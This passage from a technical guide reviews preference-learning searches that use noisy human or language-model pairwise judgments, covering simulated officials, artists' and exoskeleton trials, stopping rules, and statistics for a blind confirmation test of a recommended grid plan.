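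The assumption that better outcomes never lower utility probably explains much of this, because it rules out many utility functions that a model could otherwise learn from noisy answers. Removing the assumption made the results worse, although the networks still beat the Gaussian process. The assumption is sensible for cost and outages, but Lin and colleagues give examples where it would fail, such as a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible. An operator who builds in this assumption should also test the procedure on some simulated officials who violate it.

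The neural network search generally led to more wrong answers than the Gaussian process search, although it found better designs. The simulations by Lin and colleagues showed the same pattern, so an operator shouldn't judge a search by how many errors the person makes.

Wang and colleagues also changed the acquisition function, EUBO, to treat the estimated utilities of the two options as independent, even if the networks' estimates are correlated. Their version generally did better than the original when answers were noisy, and about as well or slightly worse when they weren't. The researchers suggest that the networks may learn false correlations from noisy answers.

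Their evidence that the networks have better uncertainty estimates is weaker. They measured the average probability that each model assigned to the correct answer, which rewards overconfidence. If an official picks A over B 76% of the time, a model that predicts 76% scores 0.64 on average, while one that predicts 100% scores 0.76. On one test problem, the Gaussian process and the networks had similar accuracy (90% and 92%) but very different scores (0.62 and 0.92). The Gaussian process may have been underconfident, but this measure can't show whether the networks were calibrated.

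All these search benchmarks used a fixed utility function and errors that were independent from one answer to the next. They are good evidence that a well-designed search can tolerate ordinary response noise, even at the error rates seen in real people. They did not test circular preferences, lasting changes of mind or an official who repeats the same misunderstanding in every answer.

### A language model in place of the person

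SEED-SET, the method of Parashar and colleagues, searches for scenarios that test the ethics of autonomous systems. In one example, a drone must decide whether to spray fire retardant on a building or explore further. The "preferred" scenario is the harder test, with more chemical damage and a higher risk of the fire spreading. Asking experts to compare many scenarios would be expensive, so a language model, GPT-4o, made the comparisons.

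The method found higher-scoring scenarios than random sampling and several simpler preference models did. Its advantage was largest on problems with many inputs, such as a power grid with 30 connection points, where modelling measured outcomes separately from preferences helped most. This is evidence that the search works when the answers follow a clear rule.

Parashar and colleagues also changed the language model's settings in the fire test, with five runs per setting:

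| What changed | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (temperature 0, original prompt, GPT-4o) | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 5.40 ± 0.58 |
| Wording of the prompt, three versions | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
| Language model, three versions | 5.37 ± 0.56 |

Temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. The scores barely changed, so the search didn't depend on one exact wording or model. But the test couldn't have detected a moderate effect. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, each average has a standard error of about 0.25, and a difference of up to about 0.7, or 13% of the score, could easily be due to chance.

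The task also left little room for disagreement. The original prompt tells the language model to prefer scenarios with a high spread factor and high chemical damage, and gives it both numbers. The vaguest version asks which scenario seems more difficult, but still names both measures. A language model that follows these instructions has no priorities of its own that could change. Parashar and colleagues also don't report how often the model changed its answer to the same question, so the scores could be stable because the answers were consistent or because the search works even when they aren't.

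The robustness tests also assume, as the method does, that users answer truthfully and have fixed preferences. None of the simulated users behaves like an official who reverses one in seven close answers, halves the weight on cost after 30 questions, or gets tired.

### A circular rule in the power-grid test

The instructions for the power-grid test may break the assumption of a single utility function. They tell the language model to prefer the plan with the higher priority score, which measures how well the plan serves rural and underserved areas. If the two scores are within 0.5 of each other, it should choose the cheaper plan instead. Consider three plans:

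| Plan | Priority | Cost | Priority − ½ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 |

B beats A because their priority scores are close and B is cheaper. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their priority scores differ by 0.8. A language model that follows the instructions perfectly will have circular preferences, much like those Tversky reported in some of his students.

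The last column uses the formula that Parashar and colleagues use to score the results of this test. The formula ranks C first, although A beats C under the rule in the prompt. They checked the formula by having the language model compare many of the sampled plans and calculating a skill rating for each, as if the plans were players in a tournament. The trends roughly matched, so the formula seems good enough to show that the search was improving. But a skill rating, like the formula, gives each plan a single number, so it can't represent a circle of preferences.

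Regret is harder to measure when the simulated person is a language model rather than a simple program, because nobody knows the language model's utility function, if it has one. A developer who can state the rule for choosing in a prompt can usually write it in a few lines of code instead, and set the error rate and the moment of change exactly. A language model is more useful when the criterion is hard to turn into numbers, for example when the plans include written descriptions. The developer then needs real people's answers to check that the language model's preferences and errors resemble theirs.

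### Do pairwise questions remove inconsistency?

Parashar and colleagues attribute the stable results to pairwise questions, which they say eliminate the uncertainty that comes from people contradicting themselves. They cite research on marking essays and judging the quality of CT scans. Pairwise comparisons may well be more reliable than ratings, because the person doesn't have to remember what a seven out of ten meant an hour ago, but the answers can still be inconsistent.

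The human data contradict the stronger claim, since people in the kidney and health studies often changed their answers when a pairwise question was repeated. The language models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* did too.

SEED-SET also includes one test with human data, a record of how people travelled between Sydney and Melbourne. The language model was given the details of 12 travellers and judged which of two new profiles was more likely to describe someone who prefers flying. The profiles it selected were close to real air travellers in average travel time and party size, but their average waiting time was 87 minutes, against 47 for the real travellers, and their average income was about 50% higher. Parashar and colleagues attribute these differences to the simulator that generated the profiles, which produced long waits too often. They may be right, but then the test reveals little about how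 well the language model imitates people. The test also compares averages, not individual choices, so it can't show whether the language model makes the same errors as a person.

### A test plan

A grid operator could test a 60-question search on 200 simulated officials. Most of their utility functions should be random draws from a model fitted to real officials' answers. Some should have a shape the model doesn't assume, such as a sharp drop in utility once an outage lasts more than four hours. Otherwise the test mainly checks that the software can recover utility functions that fit its own assumptions.

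The noise level should come from repeated questions. If the repeated pairs have a typical utility gap of 0.5, these values of σ reproduce different reversal rates:

| Reversal rate | σ |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.23 |
| 14% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.67 |

The range from 6% to 20% covers the averages for different pairs in the larger kidney study, and 30% represents an unusually unreliable official. The operator must first convert any share of changed answers to a reversal rate, so a 20% share becomes a rate of about 11%. The gap used in the calculation must come from the same pairs as the reversal rate, because applying a rate measured on close pairs to random pairs would make the simulated official far too noisy.

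The next table lists a reasonable set of faults. The "possible gain" is the difference in utility between the current plan and the best one. The pass marks are starting points that an operator should adjust to the stakes.

| Fault | Level | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exact answers | Median regret below 10% of the possible gain |
| Response noise | Reversal rates of 6%, 14%, 20% and 30% | Less regret than random questions, up to 20% |
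| Lapses | 2% and 5% coin flips, added to the 14% noise | Regret rises by less than a tenth |
| Preference noise | Varying weights, matched to the same reversal rates | No more regret than random questions |
| Missing outcome | The official cares about hospitals but the model has no such metric | The checks show that the official is more consistent than the model predicts |
| Circular preferences | The top three plans form a circle, each winning 90% of the time | The system shows all three plans |
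| Sudden change | After question 20 or 40, reversing four of ten fixed pairs | An alarm in at least 75% of runs |
| Fatigue | Noise doubles after question 30 | The system keeps the early answers in at least 90% of runs |
| Influence from the search | Each plan with long outages cuts the official's weight on outages by 2% | The recommended plan beats the current one under both the first and last weights |

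In the last row, the official's weight on outages halves after about 34 such plans. The test for sudden changes should also include officials with stable preferences, and no more than 5% of them should trigger an alarm. Without that limit, a system could pass by always raising an alarm.

The operator should define regret before the runs start. When preferences change, regret should be calculated under both the old and the new ones, because they can favour different plans. Regret has no clear meaning when preferences are circular, so the pass mark in that row is based on what the system shows the official.

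Averages can hide rare disasters, so the operator should also count how often the recommended plan is worse than the current one, and might require this to happen in fewer than 5% of runs. The tests by Wang and colleagues and in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* used 20 repetitions, which is enough to compare averages but not to rule out rare failures. If none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 runs without a failure, or 200 runs with at most four failures.

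The operator should test every method on the same 200 simulated officials, with the same random errors where possible, so that a difference in regret doesn't come from one method getting easier officials. After the separate tests, the operator should combine the most likely faults, such as a 14% reversal rate with a change of priorities after question 40. A drift alarm that works on error-free answers may be useless when the official also makes ordinary mistakes.

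If the search fails, the operator can change the part responsible and run the test again. The second test should use new simulated officials, because a system tuned on the first 200 may work only for them.

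## Deciding when to stop and confirming the result with the person

Unlike a simulated official, real people sometimes get frustrated and give up. Trials in which people steered a search have had very mixed results.

### Two artists and a search that rarely satisfied them

In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) gave two professional 3D artists a preferential search to use in their daily work for three months. The artists wanted to remove as many polygons (the small flat faces that make up a 3D model) as possible without spoiling the model's appearance. In each round, the system produced four simplified versions of the model using nine settings. The artist rated each version from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 if it was faulty, and preferential Bayesian optimization used the ratings to choose the next four.

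The artists started 549 searches and ended 415 of them after the first round, before any optimization. Of the other 134, only 16 (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory version. The artists probably ended some of the 415 because one of the first four versions was good enough, so the 134 may have been the harder models.

In a follow-up lab study, 20 people each simplified five models twice, once with the mesh lines visible and once without. Sixteen of them had no 3D experience. The models were simpler than the artists' usual ones, and the system ended each search by the 11th round. This time, 97 of 200 searches (48.5%) ended satisfactorily.

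Ratings rarely improved as the lab searches went on. In 36 of the 79 searches that lasted at least four rounds, the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. In the other 43, the average rating rose significantly in only four, and the spread of ratings narrowed significantly in only one.

These tests probably make the system look worse than it was. People who were quickly satisfied had already stopped, so the 79 searches are mostly ones that went badly. Short searches also had little chance of passing. Four average ratings can come in 24 orders, so even if they rose every round, the two-sided p would be 0.08.

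One of the artists rated two identical models 4 and 1 in the same round. In an interview, he said his ratings depended on what he had seen before, and that he tended to rate one model as terrible in every round. With that habit, his average rating would hardly rise even if the models improved. He also sometimes changed his objective partway through a search, for example to keep more visual quality and remove fewer polygons. The other artist gave a wheel the top rating without noticing that its back was faulty, because the screen showed only the front.

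The system collected four ratings per round and converted them into pairwise comparisons, so the 4 and the 1 given to two identical models became a preference for one over the other. One careless rating can distort three of the six comparisons in a round, but the standard likelihood assumes that errors in different comparisons are independent. The results are therefore weaker evidence about searches that ask people to compare one pair at a time.

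Ou and colleagues think the failures probably began with human error, but neither study had a control condition, so the cause could also have been a poor search or a simplification algorithm that couldn't produce a good enough model. To find out, an artist could browse a few hundred versions made with random settings. If none is acceptable, more consistent ratings wouldn't have helped. If some are, and a simulated artist with fixed preferences finds them through the search, inconsistent ratings become the most likely explanation.

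### Satisfaction depends on experience

In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023) had 60 people, 20 per task, steer a search for shorter news summaries, better photo colours or simpler 3D models by ranking four versions in each round. From the fifth round on, an extended form of EUBO chose the versions, and people could stop as soon as they were satisfied. The search ended after at most 20 rounds.

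More experienced people were significantly less satisfied with their results (p = 0.001). They took significantly more rounds in the photo task (p = 0.008), but there was no sign of a difference for text (p = 0.95) or 3D models (p = 0.75). "Experienced" is relative, because nobody in the photo or 3D groups called themselves an expert, and 60% of the 3D group had no work experience in the field.

On most objective measures, such as a summary's length and its overlap with a human-written one, novices did about as well as experienced people. The paper concludes that novices can match expert quality with such a system. But in the text task, these measures didn't improve significantly over the rounds, so the similar scores may only mean that the search helped neither group much. Across all three tasks, the average rating rose by 0.002 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.04 over 20 rounds. That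 average includes versions the search showed only to explore, so the best version may have improved more.

A newcomer may therefore be satisfied, and a veteran dissatisfied, with equally good plans. An operator who judges a search only by the official's satisfaction is partly measuring that official's standards.

### Pairs, ratings or rankings

A better way of collecting answers might have helped the artists. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six interfaces in a study of 360 people, reported in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which was written in 2022 but only recently released. For each interface, 30 people improved news summaries and 30 others improved photos. With two of the interfaces, people rated options, either one at a time or several at once. With another, they chose between two options or called a tie. With the other three,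 they ranked several options without ties, with ties, or with both ties and distances between the ranks. All six had an "I don't know" option.

People who rated one option at a time needed more rounds than people who compared pairs, in both tasks. The paper recommends pairs when speed matters and otherwise favours rankings with distances, but its tables show no consistent winner between those two:

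| Measure | News summaries | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
| Feeling of having given clear feedback | No significant difference (p = 0.84) | 14 points out of 100 higher with rankings |
| Utility learned by the model | Higher with pairs | Higher with rankings |

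The paper's text reports higher learned utility with rankings in both tasks, but its table shows otherwise for summaries. Either way, the comparison means little, because utility is measured only relative to the noise in people's responses, and that noise may differ between interfaces.

Ranking several options took longer per round than comparing two. An operator can also easily repeat pairs and swap their sides, which makes the noise in the official's choices easier to measure. The study gives no strong reason to abandon pairwise comparisons.

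### Searches that worked

Some of the clearest successes come from exoskeletons, powered frames that move or support a person's limbs. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) searched for the most comfortable step length for three people. Each person took 20 walks, compared each walk with the one before, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. Each person then tried the step lengths the model rated best, average and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the order the model predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times.

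The later study *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) adjusted six settings for six people, with 30 walks each. Afterwards, without telling them that the search was over, the researchers had each person compare the gait the model ranked highest with four random ones. Four people preferred the top-ranked gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once.

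That is 20 wins out of 24, but random gaits are easy to beat. A gait better than 80% of the alternatives would win about 19 of 24 such comparisons if people never made mistakes. The result is good evidence that the search found good gaits for most people, but not that it found the best ones. The person whose favourite won only once shows why an operator should check the result with each official separately.

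Visual design searches can work too. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, a 2026 study of car wheel design, people steered a search towards ten given target shapes, making 20 selections for each. They got significantly closer to the targets when the search space had five dimensions than when it had nine. In the trial by Erarslan and colleagues, all three food-extruder operators were satisfied with their final settings.

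Several differences could explain why these searches went better than the artists'. The exoskeleton searches had one to six settings instead of the artists' nine. Their users judged comfort by walking, while the artists had to inspect complicated objects for flaws and weigh appearance against polygon count. In the wheel study, the target was fixed, so people had no reason to change their objective. Exoskeleton users could also say "no preference", suggest a change and, in the later study, repeat a walk before answering.

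The standards of success also differed. The artists needed a model good enough for professional work, while the exoskeleton users only had to prefer the gait the model rated highest to much weaker ones. The artists' search might have passed the exoskeleton test, and some of the gaits might have failed a test as strict as the artists'.

### When to stop asking

In *The Intelligence in the Loop*, a doctoral thesis that includes the artists' study, Ou (2023) asks whether people will always end such a search themselves. Many experiments assume that they will. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), for example, people looking for a magazine cover photo gave feedback until they felt they had found the best image.

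Letting the person decide when to stop has the major advantage that they can consider things the model leaves out. But people may stop at the first acceptable option or give up out of frustration. One of the artists found it frustrating to see worse versions after a fairly good one. Ou and colleagues suggest letting people save good results and return to them. They haven't tested this, but it seems easy and sensible. The system should also ask the official why they are stopping, because the next step depends on whether they think the plan is good or have just had enough.

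Another rule is to stop when the model gives, say, a 95% probability that the leading plan is the best. This can take thousands of questions if two plans are almost tied, even though choosing the worse one would hardly matter. It's better to stop when the model gives a 95% probability that the leading plan's utility is within some tolerance of the best, such as 0.1. This rule will still stop too early if the model is overconfident.

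The system can also stop when more questions would improve the recommendation very little. Suppose the model rates the two leading plans equally, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the gap between them. Knowing which is better would improve the recommendation by 0.04 on average. One more answer from an official whose σ is 0.5 would improve it by only about 0.006, and 26 more answers by about 0.02. Stopping makes sense if the leading plans are already a full unit better than the current one.

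A related sign is that the official's answers about the best plans are no more consistent than coin flips. If the official still answers repeated easy pairs consistently, the best plans are probably too close to distinguish. If not, the official may be tired and need a break.

Small predicted gains and inconsistent answers only show that the plans under consideration are close to each other. The search may have missed a better kind of plan altogether. A reasonable rule for a 60-question session is to stop early only if all of these conditions hold:

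- The expected gain from another question is below a limit the operator set beforehand.
- The official is inconsistent on the closest pairs but not on the easy ones.
- The last few questions about very different plans haven't produced a serious rival.

Otherwise the session runs to its limit. The official should be free to stop at any time, but even a satisfied official should take the confirmation test before the operator adopts the plan.

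### A blind confirmation test

The confirmation test needs new answers, because the search tends to pick plans whose utility it overestimates. The operator can run it as follows:

1. Freeze the model and select the found plan, the current plan and two close rivals.
2. Describe all the plans in the same format, without names or predicted scores.
3. Schedule 20 comparisons between the found plan and the current one, and ten between the found plan and each rival. Mix them in random order, with the found plan on the left half the time.
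4. Hold half of each set on one day and half on another.
5. After the last comparison, ask the official for reasons, then reveal which plan was which.

At the pace of the pilot studies by Lin and colleagues, the 40 comparisons would take five to nine minutes in total.

One rival could be a slightly altered version of the found plan. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), people compared their preferred setting with altered versions of it after a search of 12 comparisons. The other could be the best plan under a different utility model. If a rival wins nearly every time, the search stopped too soon. If the answers split about evenly, the choice between the two plans probably matters little.

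Blinding has to last until the official has answered. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, 41 people compared language models chosen by two search methods, and 10 others compared image models, without knowing which method was which. But before rating the final models, they saw each method's total cost and details of the model it had chosen, which could have influenced their ratings. An official may also recognise the current plan from its outcomes. The operator can check for this by asking the official at the end to guess which plan was the current one.

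The second day can use the first day's order in reverse. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, people went through four conditions and then repeated them in reverse (ABCDDCBA) within a single session, on a separate day from the optimization. Each condition then has the same average position, so steadily growing fatigue affects them all equally. That study measured energy use rather than preference, but the same reasoning applies.

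An operator who wants to resolve contradictions in a person's answers should keep the original answers for estimating noise. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), people rated settings and also compared them directly. If someone chose the setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the comparison until the two agreed. This can correct slips, but it also makes people look more consistent than they are.

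The grid official can also try to find the preferred plan again by starting from a different plan and adjusting a few sliders. Ending up near the plan found earlier would be good evidence for it. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* describes earlier research in which people adjusted an ankle exoskeleton themselves, without seeing the settings, and reliably identified the assistance they preferred.

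### What 15 wins out of 20 means

If the official had no preference between the found plan and the current one, and each answer were an independent coin flip, the found plan would win 15 or more of 20 comparisons 2.1% of the time. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a two-sided p of about 0.04. Fourteen wins would give 0.12. The next table shows how often a better plan would reach 15 wins, with σ at 0.5:

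| True utility gap | Chance of winning each comparison | Chance of at least 15 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 92% | Over 99% |

The test will therefore miss a gap of 0.5 about a third of the time. With 40 comparisons and a pass mark of 27, it would detect that gap about 92% of the time. The operator should fix the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as the found plan is far enough ahead would make a lucky pass much more likely.

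These calculations assume independent answers, but one person's repeated answers usually aren't independent. The official may remember an earlier choice and stick to it. In the extreme case, the first answer is a coin flip and the other 19 repeat it, so the test gives a p-value of about two in a million from what is really one answer. Mood can also affect every answer on the same day, and a misread graph can affect every answer on both days.

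Even a weak dependence matters. If any two answers from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the approximate p for 15 wins out of 20 changes as follows:

| Schedule | Approximate p |
|---|---|
| Independent answers | 0.04 |
| Four days, five answers each | 0.09 |
| Two days, ten answers each | 0.14 |
| One day, 20 answers | 0.24 |

This is a good reason to spread the test over several days if the official has time. The operator can also simulate 20 different heat waves and show the outcomes of both plans in each one, so the official can't just repeat a remembered answer. These comparisons also test whether the official prefers the found plan under a range of conditions.

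Answers from the same official aren't independent, so if the aim is to learn what officials in general prefer, twenty answers from each of six officials are closer to six observations than to 120. If all six prefer the found plan, a test that counts each official once gives a two-sided p of 0.03. With five officials, even a unanimous result gives 0.06.

### When the person rejects the recommended plan

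Sometimes the search ends with something the person likes less than where it began. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes a participant who helped tune an artificial foot for comfort by trying each setting for 23 seconds and saying whether it was better or worse than the one before. In the final test, the participant ranked the search's starting point above both the optimized setting and a generic one. One ranking is weak evidence, since someone with no preference would rank the starting point first a third of the time, but it's still a good reason to include the starting plan in the confirmation test.

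If the official rejects the found plan, the operator should keep the current one for now. A high estimated utility is only a prediction of what the official will choose, so it is no argument against the choice itself. The way the official rejects the plan can help show what went wrong:

| What happens | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The official objects to something the model doesn't measure, such as a hospital losing power | A missing outcome | Add the outcome and ask new questions about it |
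| The official's answers to the fixed early and late pairs have also changed | New priorities | Ask which priorities should count, then refit |
| The two plans win about equally often | Little or no difference | Keep the current plan, or choose the cheaper one |
| The current plan clearly wins, and the official gives no clear reason | An overestimated utility | Add the new answers, refit and continue the search |
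| The official prefers the found plan blind but rejects it once its identity is known | Information that the test withheld, or distrust of the system | Ask what the new information changes |

The official's explanation may be wrong, so it's worth testing. If the official says the problem is a two-hour outage at a hospital, the operator can create a version of the plan without that outage and ask the official to compare it with the current plan, without saying which is which. If the official still prefers the current plan, something else is probably wrong.

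Each new candidate needs a fresh confirmation test, and repeated tests make an ineffective search more likely to succeed by luck. If the official is indifferent between the current plan and each of five candidates, the chance that at least one candidate reaches 15 wins is about 10%, even if the answers are independent. Raising the pass mark to 16 wins lowers this to about 3%. If several candidates fail, the operator should check whether the available plans include anything the official would accept before asking for another 60 answers.
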